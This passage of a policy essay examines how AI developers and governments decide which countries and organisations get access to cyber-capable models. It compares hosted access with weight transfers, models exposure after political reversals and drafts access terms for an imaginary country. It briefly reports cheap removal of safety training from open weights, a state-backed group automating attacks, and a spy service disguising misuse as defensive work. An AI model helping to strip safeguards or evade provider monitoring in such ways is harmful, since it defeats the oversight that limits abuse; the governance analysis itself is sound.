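The partnership may even discourage safety regulation. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration on regulatory policy under Pax Silica, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. In November the partners discussed creating five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" (WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026)). Governments often use that phrase for lighter regulation. If it means that here, a country could improve its standing with the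 US by relaxing rules that another supplier would want it to strengthen.

### What alliances and smuggling reveal

An alliance is evidence that a government shares some of the supplying country's security interests and is unlikely to use a model against it. It also gives the two governments a private channel for discussing suspected misuse. A supplier worried about attacks on American power stations has good reason to prefer an ally.

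An alliance is weak evidence of how well a country's banks guard their passwords or what its intelligence service does to third countries. Friendly governments also spy on each other. The UK is one of the closest US allies, yet it ordered Apple to weaken its encryption.

The supplying government is in the best position to judge an alliance, because much of the evidence is secret. That secrecy is also a weakness, since outsiders cannot tell whether a country was refused access because of a real danger or a quarrel over tariffs. Alliances usually survive a change of governing party in a democracy, but the AI privileges that the US attached to them changed three times in under two years.

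Diversion risk is narrower and easier to test. Export officials can compare a country's chip imports with its data centres, inspect sites and trace shipments. The risk has more to do with smugglers than with elections. Carnegie reports that the US restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion to China, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. A country's diversion risk can therefore rise when controls tighten elsewhere, even if its own laws stay the same.

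This ground matters most for chips and model weights, which someone can carry off or copy. With hosted access, the closest equivalent is lending or reselling an account, which the provider can often detect from its own records, whatever country the customer is in.

### Access that protects democracy

One proposal made after Project Glasswing is that developers should use access to their models to protect democratic resilience, the ability of democratic institutions to withstand attempts to overthrow or undermine them. A model that finds software flaws might help plotters disable a country's communications or power supply during a coup, but it might also help the government fix those flaws beforehand. A developer therefore affects which governments are prepared for such an attack when it chooses who gets the model first.

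The proposal builds on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and investigate the likely effects of their actions. If a developer supplies a model knowing that the recipient could use it against democratic institutions, the developer may share responsibility for the result. The principles do not mention democratic resilience, so applying them to coups extends their meaning, but this seems reasonable.

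Democracy offers a supplier some assurance that a safety law cannot, because courts, journalists and opposition parties may expose an intelligence service that misuses a model, even where AI law exempts national security. The threat of exposure makes misuse riskier for the government but doesn't prevent it, and these democratic checks don't help a hospital secure its network.

The proposal's author has serious doubts about carrying it out. A developer would have to decide which countries are democratic enough, and someone would have to settle complaints from the governments it excluded. In a country where two sides both claim to be the lawful government, supplying either one could help it win. Refusing both would also affect the outcome if one side was better prepared. The US government and American companies have a bad record of choosing winners abroad, and the author doubts that anyone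 wants Anthropic to add to it.

Countries where democracy is declining are harder still to assess. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and it is especially difficult to judge as events unfold. Independent ratings can be out of date. V-Dem's 2025 report, for example, described conditions at the end of 2024, so a supplier relying on it could act about a year late. A supplier that made its own judgment sooner might mistake an ordinary political fight for the start of a dictatorship, or influence an election by cutting off a government just before the vote.

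The proposal's democracy test could also exclude the countries that most need help with their defences. Its author suspects that moderately wealthy, heavily digital democracies may be in more danger from an AI-assisted coup than failed states. The likely warning signs include deep political division, weak civilian control of the army and dependence on a few computer systems, which are also reasons to worry about giving the government a powerful model.

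Under a weaker version, developers would avoid decisions that predictably disadvantage defenders of democratic institutions, but they would not rank countries or promote democracy. This avoids some of these problems and is easier to follow, though it doesn't help developers choose between two democracies that want the same scarce access.

Another commenter replied to the proposal by suggesting the principle "first, do no harm". New models would go first to people credibly defending the common good, not to those likely to attack their rivals. On this view, Glasswing was broadly a good example, because secure public software helps people trade and speak freely and makes sabotage and spying harder. Protecting democracies would be a welcome side effect, but not the main test.

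This answer is appealingly simple, but it leaves open whose idea of the common good would apply. An American company may think first of the people who maintain software used by American customers. Someone in a smaller country might reasonably think their own government's cybersecurity agency has a better claim. The objection is fair, but it is stronger against ranking countries than against choosing defenders, because people who disagree about whether a government is democratic can often agree that a widely used piece of software needs repair.

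### A dispute with an elected government

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows that a country's democratic status does little to settle how its government should use AI models. In 2026 they disagreed over whether the military could use Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued. RUSI reports that Trump later said the company was no longer a threat to national security.

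The government has a respectable argument. Voters choose the people who direct the armed forces, and Congress and the courts oversee them, but nobody elected Anthropic. A company that forbids a lawful use is therefore replacing public decisions with its own. But a law written before a technology existed may permit uses that lawmakers would have banned had they foreseen them. Companies are also normally free to refuse business they think is dangerous.

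A European government could win a fair election, obey its own courts and still want to use an AI model for surveillance that its foreign supplier considers abusive. That government would pass a test of whether its country is a democracy, so the supplier would learn more by asking what it intended to do with the model.

### Vetting organisations and people

In user vetting, a supplier checks whether the organisation receiving the model has something important to protect, can keep the model secure, and intends to use it defensively. Anthropic chose roughly 200 Glasswing organisations largely in this way. OpenAI has its own levels of access for security researchers and companies.

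Some vetting could apply to individuals. The commenter who proposed "first, do no harm" suggested identifying the software projects that public systems depend on and asking their leaders to name trusted people. Many of these projects are open source, and a handful of volunteers in different countries may maintain them. A rule based on countries might admit half of such a team and exclude the rest.

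Personal reputation can mislead, however. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. One of the project's maintainers had planted it after more than two years of apparently helpful work, probably under a false identity. Reputation also favours well-connected people. For example, a skilled engineer in Nairobi may have fewer contacts in San Francisco than a mediocre one in London.

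A vetted organisation can still employ people who would misuse a model. Suppose 200 organisations each give 50 employees access, and one employee in 1,000 would misuse it. About ten of the 10,000 people with access would then be misusers, even if every organisation is honest. Limiting access to a few named staff would reduce that number, as would keeping records of who used the model and for what.

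A defensive purpose is the hardest thing to verify, because finding a flaw looks much the same whether the user means to repair it or exploit it. A supplier can limit the model to software the customer owns or maintains, and check whether the customer reports and repairs the flaws found. RUSI recommends established security principles, such as giving each user only the access the task requires and ending that access after a set time.

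Unrestricted access carries its own risks. By Anthropic's account, a group backed by the Chinese state used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Customers could use that model without Glasswing-style vetting, and the case shows why a supplier might want to know more about its users than their names and payment details.

Vetting depends less on national politics than the other grounds do, because an election does not usually replace a hospital's security team. The supplier can also check much of the evidence itself, through inspections and, with hosted access, records of how the customer uses the model, without having to predict who will govern the country in three years.

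Public bodies are the exception because a new government may replace the head of a cybersecurity agency, move the agency under the interior ministry or give it new tasks. If ENISA's duties changed to include attacking foreign networks, the earlier vetting of it would be of little use. A supplier should therefore reconsider a government user after such a change, even if the country's safety law has not changed.

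Current vetting schemes are also too hard to check from outside. Some security researchers told RUSI that they did not understand what kind of access companies had given them or how freely they could test a model. If accepted users are unsure, rejected applicants will find it even harder to tell whether they were turned down for weak security or for lacking the right contacts.

### Where vetting still needs local law

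A supplier that vets its users still depends on local police and courts when something goes wrong. If a contractor at a vetted bank sells the model's findings to criminals, the supplier can do little more than close the account.

The supplier also depends on courts to protect an honest user from its own government. Suppose a telephone company passes all the supplier's tests, and then a new government orders it to run searches for the intelligence service with the model and forbids it to tell the supplier. The company may be able to challenge the order if the country has independent courts. Otherwise, it might have to obey or see its managers arrested. If it obeys, the intelligence service gets the use of a model that the supplier never approved it to use.

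Vetting therefore changes which national conditions matter. For a vetted private user, laws against computer crime, enforceable contracts and limits on secret state orders may matter more than a statute about AI developers. These protections are also older, and more people depend on them, so a new government might find them harder to weaken quietly.

| Ground | What it shows | Who can check it | Whether elections change it |
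|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | The government has imposed duties, which may or may not cover the recipient | Anyone can read the law, but judging enforcement takes local knowledge | A new majority can repeal it or stop enforcing it |
| Alliance | The government shares some of the supplying country's security interests | Mainly the supplying government | Alliances usually survive in democracies, but the access attached to them may not |
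| Diversion risk | How likely chips or copies are to reach a barred buyer | Export officials, using exporters' records and inspections | Smuggling routes matter more than elections |
| Democracy | Voters, courts and the press can restrain the government | Independent researchers, often with a delay | One ordinary election seldom does, but the winner may start weakening institutions |
| User vetting | The organisation can guard the model and has a defensive use for it | The supplier, more easily with hosted access | Mostly for public bodies, or if the government coerces a private user |

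The grounds in the table address different dangers, so they do not compete directly. A hospital's request for hosted access depends mostly on whether the hospital can be trusted, while a defence ministry's request for a copy of the weights depends mostly on whether the state can be trusted, which checking the ministry's security would not settle. Safety regulation fits neither case well, because most AI safety laws do not bind hospitals or defence ministries very tightly.

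### Who should decide

So far developers and the US government have made nearly all the decisions. The main alternative is an outside body that applies published criteria.

The case for leaving decisions to the developer is strongest when time is short. The developer's staff know what the model can do, can watch how customers use it, and can cut off a customer's access within minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic could give defenders a head start without waiting for a new law. A developer may also refuse a government that wants something dangerous, which an agency of that government is unlikely to do.

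But the developer also profits from its choices. It may favour big customers, or exclude a rival's partners and claim to be acting out of caution. Those it turns down have nowhere to appeal. If several developers each set their own rules, the least careful one may decide how widely dangerous abilities spread. Anthropic acted responsibly in April, but that does not commit it or its competitors to acting responsibly in future.

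Unlike a company, the supplying government can answer to voters. It also has spies, diplomats and investigators, so it may know that a respectable-looking buyer is a front for a foreign army. Its decisions can bind every developer in the country. When access could affect a war, many people would rather have an elected government responsible than a company's board.

The recent record is the best argument against relying on that government alone. Because its tests are classified and its framework is unpublished, outsiders can't easily tell caution from favouritism. After the June order, a group of technology and security executives prepared a letter asking officials to lift it and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. Carnegie warns that the Commerce and State Departments would not have the staff to handle dozens of separate national deals along with thousands of licences.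 Under Biden, officials took months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company.

An outside body could apply the same criteria to every developer and explain its decisions. The democratic-resilience proposal calls for an independent regulator that answers to a democratic institution, so that no single laboratory decides. AISI would have a right to test the most advanced models and could refer a dangerous one to a regulator with the power to delay its release. RUSI's less ambitious proposal starts with agreed standards. Developers, governments and evaluators would settle what "trusted partner" means and publish what triggers a review.

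RUSI also makes a good point about bargaining power. A company negotiating alone can't easily refuse a "voluntary" request from a government that has just called it a security risk. If the whole industry had agreed to a published standard, the company could point to it and ask why it should be treated differently. Governments could still apply pressure, but they would have to do so more openly.

The weakness of this option is that no such body exists. Standards organisations are slow, and the members would argue about who gets to write the criteria. RUSI proposes agreeing on minimum disclosures now and leaving formal standards for later. The EU already offers a partial example, because a public law sets out the AI Office's powers to demand access to models, and companies can challenge that law in court.

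The work could be divided. An outside body is well placed to write the criteria and hear appeals, because it has the least to gain from any particular customer. Developers already check individual users and could continue to do so. The supplying government could block a recipient on security grounds, but would have to tell the recipient why wherever secrecy allowed. The outside body still could not overrule an American export order unless US law gave it that power, and a later Congress could take the power away.

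## Setting access terms for a country whose rules may change

A country that qualifies for a model now may no longer qualify a year later. A supplier can't rule this out, however carefully it studies the country first, but it can choose terms that limit the damage. The most important choice is whether to hand over anything it can't take back.

### What a supplier can take back

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a company hosting a model can limit how much a customer uses the model, update its safeguards or retire it, as well as watch for misuse and close accounts.

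None of this works on a copy of the weights, and removing a copy's safety training can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did so with Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Once a copy has been altered this way, the supplier can learn little about it from tests of the original.

A supplier that has handed over a model's weights can still withhold updates and technical support. The country's copy would keep working but slowly go out of date.

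Cutting off a country's hosted access prevents future use of the model, but the country keeps what it has already learned. If an intelligence service uses the model to find 40 flaws in foreign software before the provider closes its account, it can still exploit each flaw until someone fixes it. Its staff will also remember any new methods of attack they learned from the model.

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) advise developers to be especially cautious about granting access they cannot withdraw. They suggest a trial period of closely monitored hosted access when the evidence about a group of users is unclear. The same advice suits a country with an uncertain political future.

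### Iran's F-14 aircraft

In 1974 Iran's shah, a close American ally, ordered 80 F-14 Tomcat fighters from the US. Iran had received 79 of them by the time a revolution overthrew him in 1979. The new government, which was hostile to the US, inherited the aircraft, their long-range missiles and crews who had trained in America.

Although the United States stopped supplying parts, Iranian pilots used F-14s to shoot down Iraqi aircraft from the first weeks of their war with Iraq in 1980. The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, and Iran kept flying some of its own long after that. In 2007 the Pentagon was shredding retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

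Ending support did limit Iran, which had to smuggle spare parts or make its own and could fly only some of its aircraft at any time. An AI model doesn't wear out, and its holder can copy the weights for almost nothing and hide them on a few drives. But it needs advanced chips to run at scale, so an export ban on chips is the closest equivalent to withholding spare parts. A model also goes out of date far sooner than a fighter aircraft.

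The Iranian case is a limited guide to elections. A revolution changed Iran's government, and the US had sold the aircraft because of an alliance with an autocrat, without relying on any Iranian law. One famous case also can't show how often this happens. But it is a good reason for a supplier to ask what the worst plausible successor government could do with something the supplier can't take back.

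### How long a changed government would hold the model

A simple calculation shows how much the form of access matters. Suppose a country reverses its AI safety rules at a constant rate, r, of 0.1 a year, or about a one-in-ten chance each year. Suppose the model stays sensitive for L years, after which anyone can get something equally capable elsewhere. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often countries reverse AI rules.

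The chance that the rules are still in place after t years is e^(−rt), so the chance that they have gone is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that second chance over the whole period from 0 to L gives the expected time that sensitive weights spend in the hands of a changed government, meaning one that has reversed the rules:

L − (1 − e^(−rL))/r

With hosted access, suppose the supplier cuts the country off 30 days after a reversal. The expected exposure is then at most 30 days times the chance of a reversal, or 30(1 − e^(−rL)) days. It can be lower because a reversal in the last 30 days of the period leaves fewer than 30 sensitive days.

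| How long the model stays sensitive (L) | Chance of a reversal in that time | Expected exposure, weights | Expected exposure, hosted access (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 4.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 1 year | 10% | 18 days | 3 days |
| 2 years | 18% | 68 days | 5 days |
| 5 years | 39% | 390 days | 12 days |

Providing weights instead of hosted access adds three days of exposure if the model stays sensitive for six months, and more than a year if it stays sensitive for five years. Exposure through weights grows so quickly because a longer period makes a reversal more likely and gives the new government more time with the model afterwards.

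These averages include cases with no reversal. If a reversal happens, the changed government holds the weights for about 92 days on average when L is six months, and for about 2.7 years when L is five years.

A country would probably want each new model when it is released. Suppose it receives new weights every six months for five years, each set stays sensitive until the next one arrives, and the supplier stops deliveries after a reversal. The expected exposure is about 36 days, which is three times the hosted figure but far below 390 days. Being able to withhold the next version is therefore very useful even to a supplier that hands over weights.

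The constant rate is the least realistic part of the calculation, because elections happen on particular dates. Suppose a supplier hands over weights that will stay sensitive for six months, an election is one month away, and there is a 20% chance that the winner repeals the rules at once. The expected exposure is 20% of five months, or about 30 days instead of 4.5. If the supplier waits until after the vote, it will know who is in office before it decides.

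The 30-day limit also depends on the supplier noticing the reversal. If the supplier takes a year to find out that a regulator has quietly stopped enforcing the law, the five-year figure for hosted access rises from 12 days to as much as 144.

Even a short exposure can be dangerous, because an attacker may need only a day. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which a model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

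Finally, the calculation is useful for comparing forms of access, but it does not predict harm, because a government can reverse its rules without misusing a model. Most governments that drop a reporting duty will not go on to attack anyone, and a government could attack someone while keeping all its rules.

### How soon open models catch up

Roughly speaking, a restricted model stops being sensitive when anyone can download an equally capable one. Several groups have measured how far such open models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

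In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one that was almost seven months older. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

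Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. When Anthropic tested it on building working attacks on part of the Chrome browser, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on this test about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. But this is one test, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag using a broader index of hacking ability.

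The gap between open and closed models is smaller for general ability. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. By 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Raschka compared them only with closed models that the public could use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind restricted models could be longer.

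An average score can also understate the gap on the hardest tasks. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives, compared with 73% for an open DeepSeek model. In the harder of two scenarios, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

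For hacking, a realistic L at the end of 2026 is therefore between four months and a year. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* similarly estimated in July that chip shortages and American efforts to stop distillation would hold Chinese developers back by months, or a year at most. If r is 0.1, the expected exposure from handing over weights is then between 2 and 18 days. Only the time left at the handover counts. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to a commentary from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, so if that model stays sensitive for seven months, only five were left after the wait.

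L could become much longer. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect security agencies to press developers not to release open models once those models become dangerous enough. If the agencies succeed, restricted models could stay sensitive for years. The estimates above cover only hacking and general ability. A model unusually good at designing pathogens might stay sensitive for longer, particularly if the developers of open models chose to leave that ability out.

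If openly available models will catch up within about six months, the objection about elections is less serious, since few governments change their rules in any given six months. The case for handing over weights at all is also weaker, because a country that can wait that long will probably be able to download a similar model.

### Choosing the terms

Kembery and Reed want developers to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking each user group's access. They were writing about company policy in general, but their idea also suits an agreement with a country.

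The first term to set is the kind of access, because most of the other terms depend on it. A supplier can cut off a country's use of a hosted model by suspending its account, but suspension has little effect if the country holds the weights.

The next term is a sunset clause. The period before access expires should reflect how fast models change, so one year seems more sensible than the four years the EU first gave the UK for data transfers. The period could be longer for a country whose rules have several of the features that make repeal difficult.

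The supplier should review its access terms after every election to check whether the government intends to keep the rules. This includes elections that the governing party wins, because governments often weaken their own rules. The review should wait until the government has taken office and published its plans, since a review during the campaign would look like a threat. Access continues in the meantime.

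Suspension triggers should depend on what a government or user does, regardless of who wins an election. A clause that ended access if a particular party won would punish voters before that party had done anything. It would also fail to cover most of the danger, since only one of the seven retreats from AI rules described earlier clearly resulted from voters choosing a different party.

A trigger also has to be precise. The two sides could argue for months about whether a new policy was "a serious weakening of AI governance", but not about whether parliament had repealed the duty to report incidents. Kembery and Reed similarly ask for definitions clear enough that outsiders can tell when a company is not following its own procedure. The supplier must also be able to observe the event, or the trigger will never operate.

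Notice gives users time to find a replacement. A hospital that has built its security work around a model may need months to change, so the supplier should promise a minimum notice period except in an emergency. An appeal protects users against mistakes and favouritism. The panel that hears it should be independent of both sides, and a suspension for suspected misuse should stay in force until the panel decides, because otherwise a user could keep using the model for attacks during the appeal.

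The last group of terms binds each user by contract. A contract can limit a hospital to using the model on its own systems, restrict access to named staff and require the hospital to report incidents to the supplier. These duties still apply if parliament repeals the safety law, though the supplier needs a working court to enforce them.

A contract can also help detect secret state orders. The user could confirm every month that no government body has demanded its access or results, and a missing confirmation would start a review. This safeguard is imperfect because a court might treat a missing confirmation as a breach of the secrecy order, and a frightened manager might sign a false one.

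### Draft terms for an imaginary country

Norland is a democracy with independent courts. Its AI law obliges organisations to report serious incidents to a regulator. An American company is offering a model that finds software flaws to Norland's cybersecurity agency, its electricity grid operator and two hospitals. The terms might be these, with illustrative time limits:

1. The company hosts the model. Nobody in Norland receives the weights.
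2. Each organisation's access ends after 12 months unless the company renews it.
3. The company reviews Norland's rules within 60 days of a government taking office after an election, even if the same party has won. Access continues during the review.
4. The company supplies no newer models and accepts no new users in Norland if parliament repeals the reporting duty, or if the regulator twice in a row fails to publish its six-monthly figures on staff, inspections and penalties.
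5. The company suspends an organisation at once if it uses the model on systems it has no permission to test, lets another body use its account, or waits more than 14 days to tell a software maker about a flaw.
6. Before ending access for any other reason, the company gives 90 days' notice and explains why in writing.
7. Norland or any of the organisations can appeal to an independent panel, which rules within 30 days. Suspensions under term 5 stay in force until then.
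8. Each organisation agrees by contract to limit access to named staff, keep records, report incidents to the company, and confirm monthly that no state body has demanded its access or results.

**Repeal.** Suppose a new party wins in May and repeals the reporting duty in November. The election leads only to a review. The repeal triggers term 4, so the four organisations keep the model they have but do not get the next one. The hospitals still report incidents to the company under their contracts, so the company loses little information about them. It knows much less about organisations it has not yet vetted, which justifies turning away new users. Norland can end the freeze by restoring the duty. If it doesn't, the company has to decide at the next expiry date whether the contracts are enough, and for the hospitals they probably are.

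**Enforcement can end without a change in the law.** Suppose the government keeps the law but cuts the regulator from 40 staff to six, without a vote in parliament. Term 4 applies only after the regulator misses its figures in both January and July, perhaps a year after the cuts. A more careful government would avoid triggering the term at all by having the regulator publish respectable figures based on easy inspections. The annual renewal gives the company another chance to notice, especially if it talks to local journalists and former inspectors as well as officials. With hosted access, the delay probably does little harm, since the company can still see how its own customers behave. If Norland held the weights, they might no longer be sensitive by the time the company noticed.

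**Misuse by the state.** In the third case, Norland's intelligence service uses the cybersecurity agency's account to look for flaws in a neighbouring country's telephone network, without any election or change in the law. If the service is careless, the company sees unfamiliar activity and suspends the account within hours. But a careful service works through the agency's own staff and searches software that Norland's ministries also use, so the work looks defensive.

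The company would then have to rely on the 14-day rule, comparing the flaws in its records with those reported to the software makers. The agency might report 19 flaws and dismiss the twentieth as a false alarm. The terms make this misuse riskier and limit how long it lasts, but they cannot rule it out, and the service keeps whatever it found. A supplier that considers this risk too high could run the model itself on software the agency submits, and send the results to the software makers before the agency sees them.

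### Dependence on a foreign supplier

Norland's government has good reason to dislike these terms, because its hospitals would come to rely on a model that a foreign company can withdraw. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* makes the same complaint about Europe and adds that access gives a country no say in how developers train and control the models.

Abecassis and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, write that a country that relies on foreign AI models risks data theft, worse trade terms and sudden restrictions, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily.

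The gap between open and restricted models gives some idea of how much losing access would matter. If open models are about half a year behind, a hospital that loses a restricted model can fall back on one that performs roughly as well as the best models did half a year ago. The fallback is also cheaper, at $2 to $3 per attempt in the Vals tests against $17 to $46 for the restricted model. The Economist recommends that governments prepare by making sure businesses can easily switch to non-American models in non-American data centres. The fallback would get worse if developers stopped releasing their best open models. Abecassis and colleagues also note that some open models' licences forbid military use.

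The other obvious remedy is guaranteed notice. With 90 days' notice, the grid operator could test a replacement before losing the original model. The company could also promise to keep an older model available after withdrawing the newest. But these promises wouldn't bind the US government, and its export order of June 2026 would have overridden them. Norland should therefore ask the US government for a similar promise, with an exception for emergencies and a duty to explain each one within a fixed time. A later president could break that promise, but breaking an agreement with another country usually does more diplomatic damage than issuing an order.

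The emergency exception would need limits, or it could apply to any case. The United States Studies Centre proposes that independent experts assess claims that someone has got around a model's safeguards, so that governments block models only on evidence that others can check. It also wants trusted allies to get priority access to the most powerful models.

### Pressure on voters

Revocable access could also influence an election, even if the supplier says nothing during the campaign. If voters know that repealing the AI law means their hospitals will lose a useful model, a party that promises repeal starts at a disadvantage. The governing party can increase that disadvantage by warning that its opponents will leave the hospitals defenceless.

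Voters normally have to consider how other countries will respond to a party's policies. A party that promises to leave a trade agreement has to explain what the country would lose, and few people think the other members should keep providing the benefits to avoid influencing the vote. An access condition is similar if the supplier published it years earlier and applies it to every country. A new condition announced three weeks before an election would be much closer to interference.

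That reply is weaker when one country supplies all the best models, because voters have no comparable alternative. The supplier can reduce the pressure by letting users who behave well keep what they already have. Under the draft terms, repeal freezes Norland's access to newer models, but its hospitals can keep using the current one for at least the rest of their 12 months. The governing party could still campaign on the freeze, but it could not truthfully claim that the hospitals would lose access the day after the election. The conditions should also cover only rules that prevent severe harm. A supplier that used the same agreement to demand lower taxes on technology companies would deserve the accusation of meddling.

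### Pooled development

Countries could also build an advanced model together and stop depending on American permission. Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies could do this by combining their computing power, researchers and data. They estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the EU 5%, but that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. A partnership would guarantee its members access to the models it built and give them a say in the training.

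Cost is the main obstacle. The same paper projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost more than $20 billion. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that data centres in several countries could jointly train one model, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest models. The United States Studies Centre argues that Australia should try to shape the terms of its access to American models rather than build its own, noting that France, Japan, South Korea and others have spent billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

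A country in Norland's position can pursue both approaches. It needs tolerable terms now because a joint model would take years, and the prospect of a joint model might help it get those terms.

Pooling would still leave the partners exposed to changes of government, because every member would hold elections. With ten members acting independently and the illustrative rate of 0.1, the chance that at least one reverses its rules within a year is 63%. A member that left with a copy of the weights would be as hard to deal with as any other country that held one. The partners would therefore have to decide at the start whether to give each member a copy or have all of them use a model hosted in a few places. Shared hosting would again leave most members depending on someone else's computers.
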